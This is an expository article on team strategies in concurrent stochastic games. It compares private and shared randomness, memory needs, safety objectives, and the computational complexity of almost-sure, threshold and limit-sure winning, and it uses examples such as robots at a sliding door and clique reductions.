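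The team can use only as many secret bits as its past play supplies, which limits what it can achieve. Suppose the team repeats matching pennies and the opponent misses a random half of the rounds. When Ada and Bertrand toss private coins, they generate two random bits, and the opponent misses one of them on average. When they both follow a shared secret bit, they use up one bit and get half a bit back on average. One private round therefore supplies enough secret bits for two coordinated rounds, so the team can win at least (1/4 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3 = 5/12 of the time.

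A team can use its past actions as shared randomness, but only those the opponent has not seen. If the opponent sees every action, the formula of Valizadeh and Gohari gives the team an average of only 1/4, whereas the team can approach 1/2 if the opponent sees none of them.

### An opponent who cannot remember

The opponent might also see everything but be unable to use what it saw earlier, as when Brice and colleagues restrict it to memoryless strategies. This is a reasonable model of an environment that follows a fixed but unknown random process. A team can need more memory against this simpler opponent than against one that remembers.

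One example is a version of team matching pennies in which Ada may wait in any round instead of making a call. If she waits, everyone sees the opponent's call, and the game returns to the start. Once she makes a call, the game ends, and the team wins if all three calls match.

A memoryless team gains nothing from waiting. Ada can wait with some probability in every round, but when she makes a call, she and Bertrand are playing the ordinary pennies game, so their best guarantee is 1/4.

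With memory, Ada waits once, and then both members repeat whatever the opponent said. They never contradict each other. If the opponent says heads with probability h in every round, they win with probability

h² + (1 − h)²,

which is smallest at h = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. Remembering one round therefore doubles the guarantee. The team cannot guarantee more than 1/2, because the opponent can toss a fair coin. But if the coin is biased, a longer wait pays. Against an opponent who says heads 60% of the time, copying one call wins 52% of the time, while a team that has waited long enough to detect the bias can win almost 60% of the time.

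The team can use the opponent's last call as a shared coin here because a memoryless opponent cannot react to it, even though it is not secret. But an opponent with memory knows that the team will repeat the last call, so it says the opposite and wins every time. A team that has learned to coordinate on past events in a fixed random environment may therefore have no protection against an opponent who adapts.

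### Staying safe for ever

The theorem about memoryless strategies does not fully extend to safety objectives. The counterexample needs only two players, so the lack of a shared coin does not cause the failure. It comes from *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007), which adapted it from an older game.

A runner hiding behind a hill wants to get home, and a thrower with a single snowball wants to stop the runner. In each round the runner hides or runs, and the thrower waits or throws. If the runner runs while the thrower waits, the runner gets home. If the runner runs as the thrower throws, the snowball hits the runner, who never gets home. If the runner hides while the thrower throws, the snowball is gone and the runner gets home. If the runner hides and the thrower waits, they play another round.

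The thrower has a safety objective, which is to keep the play from ever reaching "home". Can the thrower have a positive chance of success against every possible runner?

A memoryless thrower, who throws with the same probability in every round, cannot stop the runner. If that probability is positive, the runner can hide until the snowball is gone and then run. If it is zero, the runner can run at once.

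The thrower can succeed by throwing with a lower probability each round. Suppose the thrower throws in round k with probability 1/(k + 1)², if the game is still going. The probabilities of not throwing, multiplied over all rounds, equal 1/2, so a runner who hides forever fails to get home half the time. A runner who hides until round k and then runs is hit with probability 1/(2k(k + 1)). This probability is 1/4 in the first round and about 0.5% in the tenth, and it stays above zero in every round.

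To follow this strategy, the thrower has to count rounds without limit. De Alfaro and colleagues show that no strategy with bounded memory is enough if it depends only on past states, as strategies do in their model. Hidden memory makes the task much easier, as Cristau, David and Horn (2010) point out in *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?* The thrower secretly tosses a coin at the start and, depending on the result, either never throws or throws with probability 1/2 in every round. Two memory states are enough because the runner never knows which plan the thrower is following.

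In this game the thrower has a positive chance of winning against every runner, but that chance can be arbitrarily small. A runner who runs with a small probability ε in each round gets home with probability at least 1 − ε, so the thrower's value is 0. This cannot happen with a reachability objective. Once a team has fixed its strategy for reaching a target, some response by the opponent minimizes the team's chance. If that minimum exceeds t, the team's chance exceeds t by at least a fixed margin against every response.

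Memory is much less important if the team only wants to guarantee its value. *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* (2012) proves that every two-player safety game has an optimal memoryless strategy, and the same idea works for teams without shared randomness. Value iteration starts with 1 at the safe states and 0 at the unsafe ones, and its values fall to a limit w. In each state, the members play a distribution that achieves Pre(w), so the expected value of w never falls. The team's chance of still being safe after any number of rounds is then at least the value of w at the starting state, which is also the most the team can guarantee. A team that only has to stay safe therefore does not need memory, unlike the robots at the door.

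Infinite memory can therefore matter only when the threshold exactly equals the value, as it does for the thrower at t = 0. Brice and colleagues leave the safety threshold problem for teams open. With two players, one can solve it by checking whether the opponent has a strategy that makes the other player fail often enough. This test can give the wrong answer for a team with private coins, because an opponent who must commit to a strategy first may be unable to keep the team from exceeding its max-min value.

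## Why is it hard to tell whether the team can win with probability 1?

In the sliding door example, the robots can win with probability 1 if they share a coin, but with private coins they cannot guarantee a winning probability above 1/3. This game is small enough to solve by hand. For larger games, a fast algorithm can decide whether a team with shared randomness can win with probability 1, but the same question is NP-complete when the members have only private randomness.

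### Only the supports matter

The support of a strategy in a given state is the set of actions that it plays there with positive probability. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* proves that if a memoryless team strategy wins with probability 1, so does every other memoryless team strategy with the same supports. With a shared coin, for example, the robots can push left together half the time or only 1% of the time. If the opponent always keeps the left side open, the 1% strategy takes 100 rounds on average instead of two, but the object still goes through with probability 1.

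The opponent can keep a memoryless team's chance of winning below 1 only by bringing the play, with positive probability, into a trap. A trap is a set of non-target states in which the opponent always has an action that is certain to keep the play inside the set. Whether the play can enter a trap depends only on which moves between states are possible, and these stay the same if the team changes its probabilities but not its supports.

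This is not true of strategies that change over time. Suppose a single player repeats ordinary matching pennies until the first match, and says heads in round k with probability 1/(k + 1)². Both calls are in the support in every round, but the player still has an even chance of never matching an opponent who always says heads, because these are the same probabilities the thrower used in the snowball example.

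### Why the problem is easy with shared randomness

To win almost surely, a team must stay in states from which it can still win with probability 1. It must also make progress possible in every round, whatever the opponent does. A joint action is safe if it cannot lead out of those states under any opponent action.

With shared randomness, the team's support can be any set of joint actions. If two sets contain only safe joint actions, so does their union. A larger support also never makes progress harder, because the opponent needs a single action that blocks every joint action in it. The team therefore loses nothing by including every safe joint action in its support.

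The algorithm that de Alfaro and colleagues give for two-player games starts with all states and all joint actions. It finds the largest set of non-target states to which the opponent can confine the play while the team uses every joint action it has left. It deletes this set, along with any states from which the team cannot be certain of avoiding it, and then deletes every joint action that might lead to a deleted state. Deleting joint actions may let the opponent confine the play to other states, so the algorithm repeats these steps until nothing changes. The team wins almost surely from the remaining states by choosing uniformly among the remaining joint actions.

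In the sliding door example, the opponent can at first confine the play only to the state in which the object is broken. The algorithm deletes that state and the two joint actions in which the robots push in different directions, which leaves "both left" and "both right". The opponent cannot block both with one position of the door, so the algorithm stops and the starting state is winning.

The running time is at most quadratic in the size of the game's transition table. That table already has an entry for every joint action, so it does not grow when the team is treated as a single player.

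### Why private coins force a choice

With individual randomness, each member has a separate support, and the team's support is their Cartesian product, which contains every combination of the members' actions. The object is safe if both robots always push left, or if both always push right. But if each robot sometimes pushes left and sometimes pushes right, they will sometimes push in opposite directions and break the object, so any team support that contains both safe joint actions also contains the two unsafe ones.

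The robots therefore have only two safe supports, each with one joint action. The opponent can block either one by keeping the other side open, so the robots cannot win with probability 1.

In larger games there may be too many safe supports to try. Suppose two drones each pick one of m corridors and crash if they pick the same one. A support is safe if the drones' sets of corridors do not overlap. The largest safe supports divide all the corridors between the drones, and there are 2ᵐ − 2 ways to do this. With 30 corridors, the drones have 900 joint actions but more than a billion such divisions, and no division contains another. A team with shared randomness would keep the 870 joint actions in which the corridors differ.

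The right division depends on the opponent's possible actions. If one of them lets the drones make progress only through corridors 3 and 8, one drone must have corridor 3 and the other corridor 8. Every other action may add its own requirement, and a division that meets one requirement may fail another.

### Memory does not help

Brice and colleagues show that a team that can win almost surely can do so with a memoryless strategy, so the search does not have to consider supports that change with the history, which would make it harder. This result does not follow from the theorem in the previous section, because that theorem could give a different memoryless strategy for each threshold below 1, none of which wins with probability 1.

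The proof again gives each state a level, which now measures its distance from the target in rounds. Let W be the set of states from which the team can win almost surely, using memory if necessary. The target states have level 0. Any other state in W has level k + 1 if it has no lower level and the members can choose their distributions so that

- the play is certain to stay in W for the next round, whatever the opponent does, and
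- against every opponent action, the next state has level k or lower with positive probability.

Every state in W has a level. Suppose instead that some states in W have none, and that the play starts in one of them. The team's winning strategy keeps the play in W, because the opponent can keep the team's chance of winning below 1 from any state outside it. Since the current state has no level, the opponent has an action that ensures the next state has no level either. If the opponent chooses such an action in every round, the play never reaches a target, which contradicts the assumption that the team's strategy is winning.

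The members can now play, in each state of W, the distributions that gave the state its level. Let m be the highest level, and let p be the smallest probability with which the level falls in a single round. There are finitely many states and actions, so p is above zero. In any m rounds, the play reaches a target with probability at least pᵐ. The probability that it has not done so after jm rounds is at most

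(1 − pᵐ)ʲ,

which goes to zero as j grows. The same bound limits the average time to win to m/pᵐ rounds.

Only the supports matter, so each member can choose uniformly from a list of allowed actions. An almost-sure controller for one robot is then one such list per state.

The levels also show that the hard part is deciding, for a single state, whether the members have supports that are safe together and leave the opponent no way to block progress. Once W and the lower levels are known, the members can choose their supports in each state separately, because a choice in one state never conflicts with a choice in another. An algorithm can find W by starting with all the states, working out the levels, deleting the states that have none, and repeating.

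If each member has only two actions, even this question is easy. Each member then has three possible supports, so a team of n members has 3ⁿ combinations to try. That is less than 4ⁿ, the square of the number of joint actions in the table. A team of ten has 59,049 combinations and 1,024 joint actions. The same argument gives a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed limit on the number of actions per member, however large the team. The almost-sure problem becomes hard when members have many actions.

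### A certificate that is quick to check

The problem is in NP because the supports and levels form a short certificate. A verifier can use the transition table to check that play never leaves W and can always move to a lower level.

Brice and colleagues turn this check into a logical formula for a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. One group of variables records which states are in W, another records the level of each state, and a third records which actions are in each member's support. The formula requires the following:

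- The starting state is in W. Every state in W has exactly one level, no other state has a level, and the target states have level 0.
- In every state in W, each member has at least one action in their support.
- If a joint action is made up of actions in the members' supports, it leads only to states in W, whatever the opponent does.
- From every state in W with a level above 0, and for every opponent action, some joint action in the supports can lead to a state with a lower level.

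The published formula must also require that only target states have level 0. Otherwise, a solver could assign level 0 to a starting state that the play never leaves. The progress condition would not apply to that state, so the solver would wrongly report a win.

A more compact version does not have this gap, because it requires progress from every non-target state in W. It encodes the levels in binary, so a game with 1,000 states needs about 10,000 variables for the levels instead of about a million. The formula requires the highest digit in which two levels differ to be 0 for the next state and 1 for the current one.

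For the sliding door, no assignment satisfies the formula. When the left side is open, progress requires "left" to be in both robots' supports, and when the right side is open, it requires "right" to be in both. One robot may then push left while the other pushes right, which violates the safety condition. With shared randomness, the formula would have one variable for each joint action, so an assignment could allow only "both left" and "both right".

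### From cliques to games

A clique in a graph is a set of vertices that are all joined to each other by edges. Deciding whether a graph has a clique of k vertices is NP-complete. Brice and colleagues translate this problem into a game with two team members, one opponent and three states, so deciding whether the team can win with probability 1 is NP-hard even with that few players and states.

Ada and Bertrand claim to know a clique whose vertices have the numbers 1 to k. In every round, each names an index from 1 to k and a vertex of the graph. At the same moment, the opponent names a pair of indices (i, j), which may be equal. If Ada's index is not i or Bertrand's is not j, they all play another round. If both match, the game ends as follows:

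- If i = j, the team wins if Ada and Bertrand named the same vertex, and otherwise loses.
- If i ≠ j, the team wins if an edge joins their two vertices, and otherwise loses.

The opponent secretly asks Ada for vertex number i and Bertrand for vertex number j, and neither player learns either question. A round counts only if each player happens to answer the question they were asked. Against an opponent who always asks for (i, j), the team's chance of winning is therefore its chance of passing the check in a round that counts.

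Suppose first that the graph has a clique c₁, …, c_k. Ada and Bertrand each privately draw an index z uniformly at random and name the vertex c_z. Both indices match the opponent's with probability 1/k² in every round, so with probability 1 a round eventually counts. In that round, they have named either the same vertex or two vertices of the clique, as the check requires. They therefore never lose, and they win after k² rounds on average.

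Now suppose that the team can guarantee a probability greater than 3/4. By the theorem on thresholds, it can do so with a memoryless strategy. Both members must name every index with positive probability, because if either never named j, the opponent could ask for (j, j) forever and the game would never end.

Let a_j(v) be the probability that Ada names vertex v when she names index j, and let b_j(v) be the same for Bertrand. If the opponent always asks for (j, j), the team wins with probability

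Σ_v a_j(v) b_j(v).

This is a weighted average of the numbers a_j(v), so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If no vertex had a_j(v) above 1/2, the team would win at most half the time. So for each index, Ada has a favourite vertex that she names more than half the time when she names that index. Bertrand does too, by the same reasoning.

Ada and Bertrand must have the same favourite c_j for each index j. If their favourites differed for some j, then when the opponent asked for (j, j), both players would name their favourites in more than a quarter of the rounds that count. The team would lose each time, so its chance of winning would be below 3/4.

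An edge must also join c_i and c_j whenever i ≠ j. Otherwise, an opponent who always asked for (i, j) would again make the team lose more than a quarter of the time. Since no edge joins a vertex to itself, c_i and c_j must be different vertices. The favourites are therefore k different vertices with an edge between every two, so they form a clique.

So the team can win with probability 1 if the graph has a clique of k vertices, and can guarantee at most 3/4 if it does not. In fact, without a clique the team cannot guarantee more than x = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. If it guaranteed more than x, each favourite would have a probability above x, and a conflict between two favourites would make the team lose with probability above x². Its chance of winning would then be below 1 − x², which equals x, contradicting the guarantee.

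The translation takes polynomial time. Each member has k actions for every vertex of the graph and the opponent has k² actions, so the transition table is reasonably small. A fast algorithm for deciding almost-sure winning could therefore be used to check quickly whether any graph has a clique of a given size.

De Alfaro and Faella showed in 2003 that the almost-sure problem is NP-complete, as *Limit-sure Winning* acknowledges. The clique games add the gap below 1, so the same reduction also works for the threshold problem and for limit-sure winning.

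### A graph with three vertices

The graph with vertices x, y and z and edges from x to y and from y to z has no clique of three vertices, because no edge joins x and z. How well can Ada and Bertrand do in the game on this graph with k = 3?

The players don't need z. Its only neighbour, y, is also the only neighbour of x, so they can always say x instead of z without doing worse. They then need to give the same answer when the opponent asks for equal indices and different answers when the indices differ.

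If they always choose between x and y with fair private coins, they pass every check with probability 1/2. They cannot do better. Suppose Ada says y with probability p for some index, and Bertrand says y with probability q for the index the opponent asks of him. Their answers agree with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2).

Ada and Bertrand can pass the check for (j, j) more than half the time only if p and q lie on the same side of 1/2, so that they favour the same vertex for index j. They can pass the check for two different indices more than half the time only if they favour different vertices for them. Three indices would then need three different vertices, but only x and y are available, so the team cannot pass every check more than half the time, and its value is exactly 1/2.

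Adding an edge between x and z turns the graph into a triangle. The team can then assign one vertex to each index and win with probability 1, up from the 1/2 it could guarantee without the edge. Winning takes nine rounds on average.

With shared randomness, the team would not need that edge. Ada and Bertrand could draw both indices from the shared source, so each would know the other's. If the indices were equal, they would both name x, and if not, Ada would name x and Bertrand y. They would match the opponent's indices in one round out of nine and never fail a check. This works in every graph with at least one edge, whether or not it has a clique.

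With private coins, Ada does not know which index Bertrand has drawn, so her vertex for index 1 has to fit his vertices for indices 1, 2 and 3 at once. This forces the team to find a real clique.

### When certainty is easy to decide

Randomising does not help a team reach its target surely. If the members draw between several joint actions, every one of those actions must lead to success, so the team could always play just one of them. Shared randomness makes no difference, since a fixed joint action needs no coordination during play.

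De Alfaro and colleagues give an algorithm for this problem that takes time linear in the size of the game. It starts with the set of target states and repeatedly adds any state in which some joint action is certain to lead to a state already in the set, whatever the opponent does, until there are none left to add. From every added state, the team can reach the target within as many rounds as the game has states. At the sliding door, the algorithm adds nothing because the opponent can block any fixed pair of pushes.

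Staying safe is just as easy if the team only needs to do so with probability 1. Brice and colleagues show that a team that can do this has a deterministic strategy under which no play ever becomes unsafe. For each state from which the team can stay safe with probability 1, the team chooses any joint action that a successful strategy from that state plays first with positive probability. Every state this action can lead to must also be one from which the team can stay safe with probability 1. Otherwise, the opponent could reach a state where this fails with positive probability, and then make the team fail with positive probability. The members can therefore always play the chosen joint action in each state.

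The algorithm starts with all the safe states and deletes any state where no joint action is certain to keep the play in the remaining states. It repeats this until nothing changes, which also takes linear time with a suitable data structure. *Limit-sure Winning* shows that the answer is the same even if the team only needs to win with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

Safety is easy because the team never has to make progress. If a support is safe, so is every smaller one, so the members can shrink it to a single joint action. A single joint action is always a product, so the team can play it without shared random bits. For example, if a network of sensors can avoid losing contact with its base with probability 1, its engineers can give every sensor a fixed table of actions and leave out the random number generators. Reaching a target almost surely is harder because the team may need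 several joint actions to keep the opponent from blocking it, and members who randomize privately among them may also produce unsafe combinations.

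## How hard is it to tell whether the team can exceed a given probability?

To decide whether a team can win with probability 1, an algorithm only has to find which actions the members should use. Most teams cannot win with probability 1, and for them the exact probabilities of those actions matter too. The threshold problem is to decide whether some choice of probabilities guarantees that the team wins with probability more than t (strict) or at least t (non-strict).

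### One round with shared randomness

Let u(a, b) be the team's payoff when the members play the joint action a and the opponent plays b. With shared randomness, the team chooses a probability x(a) for every joint action. Its best guarantee is the largest t for which

Σₐ x(a) u(a, b) ≥ t for every opponent action b,

Σₐ x(a) = 1, and x(a) ≥ 0 for every a.

This is a linear program, because the constraints only add up multiples of the unknowns, so it can be solved in polynomial time. If the payoffs are fractions, the best t is also a fraction, short enough to compare easily with a threshold, whether or not the inequality is strict.

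### One round with private coins

Without shared randomness, Ada plays action i with probability p(i) and Bertrand plays action j with probability q(j), so x(i, j) becomes p(i)q(j). The program is now to find the largest t for which

Σᵢ Σⱼ p(i) q(j) u(i, j, b) ≥ t for every opponent action b,

Σᵢ p(i) = 1, Σⱼ q(j) = 1, and no probability is negative.

If each member has ten actions, this program has 20 unknown probabilities, compared with 100 in the linear program. But this program is still much harder to solve because it multiplies the unknowns together.

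One difficulty is that the best guarantee may be irrational, even if every payoff is 0 or 1. Hansen, Hansen and colleagues (2008), in *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values*, give a small example. In terms of Ada and Bertrand, the opponent picks one of three tests while they each say heads or tails. The team passes the first test if Ada says heads, the second if Bertrand says heads, and the third if at least one of them says tails. With private coins, the guarantee is

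min{ p, q, 1 − pq },

where p and q are their chances of saying heads. It is largest when p = q = 1 − p², which gives (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. With shared randomness, the team can choose evenly among "both heads", "only Ada heads" and "only Bertrand heads", and it passes every test with probability 2/3. It cannot do better, because no pair of calls passes more than two tests.

Improving one member at a time also may not lead to the best plan. With Bertrand's probabilities fixed, finding Ada's best ones is a linear program, and vice versa. But suppose that in team matching pennies Ada says heads 90% of the time. Bertrand's best reply is to say heads 10% of the time, which guarantees the team 9%. Ada's best reply is then to stay at 90%, so the search stops at 9%, although the team could guarantee 25%.

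### Turning equations into a game

Brice and colleagues show in *Dicey Games* that the non-strict problem is no easier than solving polynomial systems in general, even with two team members and even though the products in this program have a special form. They start from the ∃R-hard problem of deciding whether a system of quadratic equations has a solution in real numbers whose squares add up to at most 1.

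A few substitutions make the unknowns look like probabilities:

- Write each unknown as the difference of two non-negative numbers, and each equation as two inequalities.
- Scale the new unknowns down until they add up to at most 1, and add one more unknown to bring the sum to exactly 1.
- Multiply each linear term by the sum of the unknowns and each constant by the square of that sum. This changes nothing, since the sum is 1, but every term now contains a product of two unknowns.

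The system now consists of inequalities of the form

Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i, j) xᵢ xⱼ ≥ 0,

where the unknowns are non-negative and add up to 1.

In the corresponding game, Ada and Bertrand each name one of the unknowns. The opponent has one action for every inequality, under which the team's payoff is c(i, j) if Ada names xᵢ and Bertrand names xⱼ. The opponent also has two actions for every unknown xᵢ, whose expected payoffs depend on the difference between how often the two members name it. Under one, the team gains 1 if only Bertrand names xᵢ and loses 1 if only Ada does. The other swaps the gain and the loss.

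If Ada names xᵢ with probability pᵢ and Bertrand names it with probability qᵢ, these two actions give the team expected payoffs of qᵢ − pᵢ and pᵢ − qᵢ. The team can therefore guarantee at least 0 only if both members use the same probabilities. Then the action for an inequality has expected payoff Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i, j) pᵢ pⱼ, which is at least 0 exactly when the probabilities satisfy the inequality. So the team can guarantee at least 0 if and only if the original equations have a solution.

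The equation x₁² = 2x₂² with x₁ + x₂ = 1 has only one non-negative solution, in which x₁ = 2 − √2, or about 0.586. In the corresponding game, one of the opponent's actions gives the team 1 if both members name x₁ and −2 if both name x₂, and another gives the opposite payoffs. With private coins, Ada and Bertrand avoid an expected loss only if each names x₁ with probability exactly 2 − √2. With shared randomness, they can avoid it using rational probabilities, by both naming x₁ two thirds of the time and both naming x₂ otherwise.

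The proof does not carry over to the strict problem. The payoffs qᵢ − pᵢ and pᵢ − qᵢ add up to 0, so the team cannot guarantee more than 0 in any of these games, whether or not the equations have a solution.

The program for private coins is a system of polynomial inequalities, so both versions of the one-round problem are in ∃R when the input lists every payoff in a table. The non-strict version is therefore ∃R-complete.

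### Holding down a third player

Game theorists have studied the same problem from the opponent's side. A player's minmax value is the lowest payoff the other players can hold that player to if they commit to their strategies first. When two players without shared randomness try to hold down a third, they are the team and the third player is the opponent. If one side wins and the other loses, the opponent's minmax value is 1 minus the team's max-min value.

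Hansen (2017) had already proved, in *The Real Computational Complexity of Minmax Value and Equilibrium Refinements*, that the decision problem for minmax values is ∃R-complete with three or more players. In the version that Schaefer and colleagues list, the problem is to decide whether the minmax value is at most 0, which is a non-strict threshold for the team.

Interest in computing these values came from the folk theorem, which describes the payoffs that players can sustain when they repeat a game forever. In its proof, the players threaten to punish anyone who deviates by holding that player to their minmax value. As Hansen and colleagues recount, Borgs and others showed in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2008) that even approximating this value is NP-hard with three players, if the allowed error shrinks polynomially as the game grows.

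Hansen and colleagues give another proof that uses cliques and a single round. Ada and Bertrand each name an index from 1 to k and a vertex of a graph, while the opponent picks one of them and guesses that member's index. The team loses if the guess is right or if the two answers could not both come from the same numbered clique. If the graph has a clique of k vertices, the members can draw their indices uniformly and win with probability 1 − 1/k. If it has none and k is at least 5, they can guarantee at most

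1 − 1/k − 1/(4k²).

For k = 10, these numbers are 90% and 89.75%. A threshold between them separates the two cases whether the team must exceed it or only reach it, so both versions of the one-round problem are NP-hard.

### Approximate answers in one round

A designer might not need to distinguish 90% from 89.75%, and Hansen and colleagues give an algorithm for rougher answers. It is based on a theorem by Lipton and Young about two-player games with n actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. In such a game, a player can come within ε of the best guarantee by choosing uniformly from a list of about (ln n)/(2ε²) actions, which may contain repeats.

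If Bertrand keeps to his best probabilities, Ada and the opponent are playing a two-player game, so Ada can switch to such a list and lose at most ε. Bertrand can then do the same while Ada keeps to her list. Some pair of lists is therefore within 2ε of the best plan, and the algorithm tries all pairs. For a fixed error, its running time is n raised to a multiple of log n, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. The search is still infeasible in practice, since with 1,000 actions per player and a total error of 0.1, each list has 1,382 entries.

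Always answering 1/2 gives an error of at most 1/2, so the interesting question is whether a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee some smaller fixed error. According to *Approximating the minmax value of 3-player games within a constant* (Eickmeyer, Hansen and Verbin, 2012), an algorithm with an error below about 0.19 could also detect planted cliques. That problem is to tell whether someone has added edges to a random graph to turn a few randomly chosen vertices into a clique. Researchers have found this hard when the clique is small, but it is not known to be NP-hard.

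In the games of Eickmeyer and colleagues, Ada and Bertrand name vertices of a graph. One of the opponent's actions checks that an edge joins the two vertices, and the others punish a member who concentrates on too few vertices. The team can almost always win if the graph has a planted clique, but otherwise it can guarantee a winning probability of little more than 0.618. The difficulty of telling these cases apart is unlikely to come from NP-hardness, because the list algorithm would then solve every problem in NP in little more than polynomial time.

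### When the opponent has few actions

The problem is easier if the opponent has only d actions, even if the members have many. If Bertrand's probabilities are fixed, Ada has a best reply that uses at most d actions. Once her reply is fixed, Bertrand also has a best reply that uses at most d actions. An algorithm can therefore try every pair of sets of d actions, one for each member, and solve a small polynomial system for each pair. Hansen and colleagues show that this takes polynomial time for any fixed d, although the exponent grows with d.

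An algorithm whose exponent grew much more slowly than d would also speed up deciding whether a graph has a clique of k vertices. Solving the one-round clique game answers that question, and the opponent in that game has only 2k actions.

With two opponent actions, two members and payoffs of 0 or 1, the answer takes one of only four values:

- 0 if one of the opponent's actions always beats the team;
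- 1 if some joint action beats both of the opponent's actions;
- 1/2 if neither holds, but one member has a fixed action that lets the other play ordinary matching pennies against the opponent;
- 1/4 in all other games, as in team matching pennies.

### A formula for many rounds

In a game with many rounds, the team can exceed a threshold only if it can do so with a memoryless strategy. The unknowns are therefore the probabilities p(s, i) and q(s, j) with which Ada and Bertrand play their actions in each state s, and a number v(s) for the team's chance of winning from s. A natural attempt at a formula sets v to 1 at the target states and requires, for every other state s and every opponent action b,

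v(s) ≤ Σᵢ Σⱼ p(s, i) q(s, j) Σᵣ P(r | s, i, j, b) v(r),

where P(r | s, i, j, b) is the probability that the next state is r. The formula also requires v to exceed t at the starting state.

This formula has the false solutions that value iteration avoids by starting from zero. At the sliding door, for example, v can be 1 at the start if both robots always push left. A state that always leads back to itself also allows false solutions, because its only constraint is v(s) ≤ v(s).

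The formula cannot simply ask for the smallest solution, because an existential formula can only require that certain numbers exist, not that no smaller ones do. In *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team*, Brice and colleagues solve this by discounting. They multiply the right-hand side by an unknown λ between 0 and 1:

v(s) ≤ λ Σᵢ Σⱼ p(s, i) q(s, j) Σᵣ P(r | s, i, j, b) v(r).

A win after k rounds is now worth λᵏ instead of 1, so each round spent going in circles reduces the value of a later win. If the robots always push left, the constraint for a closed left side becomes v ≤ λv, so v must be 0.

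With fair coins, the constraint at the start of the sliding-door game is v ≤ λ(1 + v)/4, so the largest possible v is λ/(4 − λ). For a threshold of 0.33, λ = 0.993 is close enough to 1, because it makes the largest v about 0.3302. Nobody has to find this λ in advance, since the formula only requires that one exists.

Every solution of the discounted formula describes a strategy that wins with probability greater than t. Applying the constraint repeatedly shows that v at the starting state is at most the expected discounted payoff, whatever the opponent does. A winning play has a discounted payoff of at most 1 and any other play has 0, so the probability of winning is at least v, which exceeds t.

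Conversely, suppose the team has a memoryless strategy that guarantees more than t. The opponent only needs to consider the finitely many deterministic memoryless responses. Against each one, the expected discounted payoff approaches the probability of winning as λ approaches 1, so some λ below 1 keeps the payoff above t against all of them. The corresponding values of v satisfy the formula. Since the formula has polynomial size, the strict threshold problem is in ∃R.

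Replacing "more than t" with "at least t" in the formula would not solve the non-strict problem. The robots can guarantee exactly 1/3, but λ/(4 − λ) stays below 1/3 for every λ below 1, so the changed formula would wrongly give the answer "no" at t = 1/3.

### Where the square roots come from

Many rounds make the threshold problem difficult even for a single player. Suppose a player and an opponent each say heads or tails. The player wins if the calls differ and loses if both are tails. If both are heads, a public coin toss decides whether the player loses or the two play again.

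Let v be the player's best guarantee, and suppose the player says heads with probability h. Against tails, the player wins with probability h. Against heads, the chance is 1 − h + hv/2. At the best h, both equal v, so

v² − 4v + 2 = 0,

and v is 2 − √2. A one-round game between two players with rational payoffs always has a rational value, but here the chance of playing again puts v on both sides of the equation.

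If a game begins with a random move to one of several games like this, the value of the whole game is an average of their values. Comparing that average with a threshold can require comparing a sum of square roots with a fraction. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that the threshold problem for two players is square-root-sum-hard. Brice and colleagues note that the result also applies to teams, since a team may have only one member whose actions matter.

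### What is harder without shared randomness

The table gives the known bounds for games whose input lists every transition or payoff.

| Problem | Shared randomness | Individual randomness |
|---|---|---|
| One round, at least t | in P | ∃R-complete |
| One round, more than t | in P | in ∃R; NP-hard |
| Many rounds, more than t | in ∃R; square-root-sum-hard | in ∃R; NP-hard and square-root-sum-hard |

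In a one-round game, shared randomness turns a hard problem into a linear program. With many rounds, the difference is less clear, because nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for the strict problem even with shared randomness. *Limit-sure Winning* (Brice and colleagues, October 2026) still gives ∃R as the upper bound for both settings.

Deciding whether the team can exceed a given probability is NP-hard when the players have only private coins. Nobody has shown this for teams with shared randomness, but that version might also be NP-hard, so the result does not prove that the version with private coins is harder.

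The repeated clique game from the previous section also shows that the team's value is hard to approximate. That value is 1 if the graph has the clique and at most about 0.618 if it does not. An algorithm with an error below about 0.19 could tell these cases apart, so achieving that error is NP-hard in games with many rounds. For one-round games, the evidence that this error is hard to achieve comes from the planted clique problem.

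The difference comes from retries. In the repeated game, a round counts with probability 1/k² when the members draw their indices uniformly, so the team's chance of winning is a ratio of two small probabilities. An error that hardly matters in a single round can greatly change this ratio. The approximation algorithm would need lists of more than k⁴ entries to keep the error well below 1/k², and trying all such lists could take exponential time.

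The ∃R-hardness of the one-round problem carries over to the non-strict problem with many rounds. Let M be the largest absolute value of any payoff in the game built from equations. If a pair of answers and an opponent action give a payoff of c, the new game moves to the target with probability (M + c)/(2M) and otherwise to a state the team can never leave. The team can win this game with probability at least 1/2 exactly when it can guarantee an expected payoff of at least 0 in the old one. An upper bound is harder to prove, because the theorem on memoryless strategies covers only teams that can exceed the threshold, and *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* gives no algorithm for the non-strict version.

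## When can a team come arbitrarily close to certainty?

A team that cannot win with probability 1 may still be able to make its chance of failure as small as it likes. The robots at the sliding door cannot do this, because they can never guarantee more than a 1/3 chance of winning. *Limit-sure Winning*, by Brice and colleagues, describes another door where it is possible.

### The guarded door

Two robots try to get one of them through a narrow door. In every round each robot either crosses or hides, and at the same moment the opponent scans one of them.

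- If both robots cross, they break in the doorway and the team loses.
- If one robot crosses and the opponent scans the other, the team wins.
- If one robot crosses and the opponent scans it, the robot fails to get through, but the team can try again.
- If both hide, they play another round.

With a shared coin, the robots can toss to decide who crosses, so they never collide. They get through in half the rounds and win almost surely.

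With private coins, let each robot cross with a small probability ε. If the opponent scans the first robot, the team wins the round when the second crosses and the first hides, which has probability ε(1 − ε). The robots collide with probability ε², and otherwise they play again. The numbers are the same if the opponent scans the second robot. The team's chance of eventually winning is therefore

ε(1 − ε) / (ε(1 − ε) + ε²) = 1 − ε.

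Halving ε roughly halves the chance of success in a round but divides the chance of a collision by four, because a collision requires two rare events at once and a success requires only one.

No strategy wins with probability exactly 1. To rule out a collision, at least one robot must be certain to hide in each round. The opponent knows the strategy, so it can scan the other robot in each round, and neither ever gets through. This argument also applies to strategies that change over time.

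A smaller chance of error means a longer game. Each round ends the game with probability ε(1 − ε) + ε² = ε, so the game lasts 1/ε rounds on average. The robots need an average of 100 rounds for a 99% chance of winning and a million for 99.9999%, compared with two if they shared a coin.

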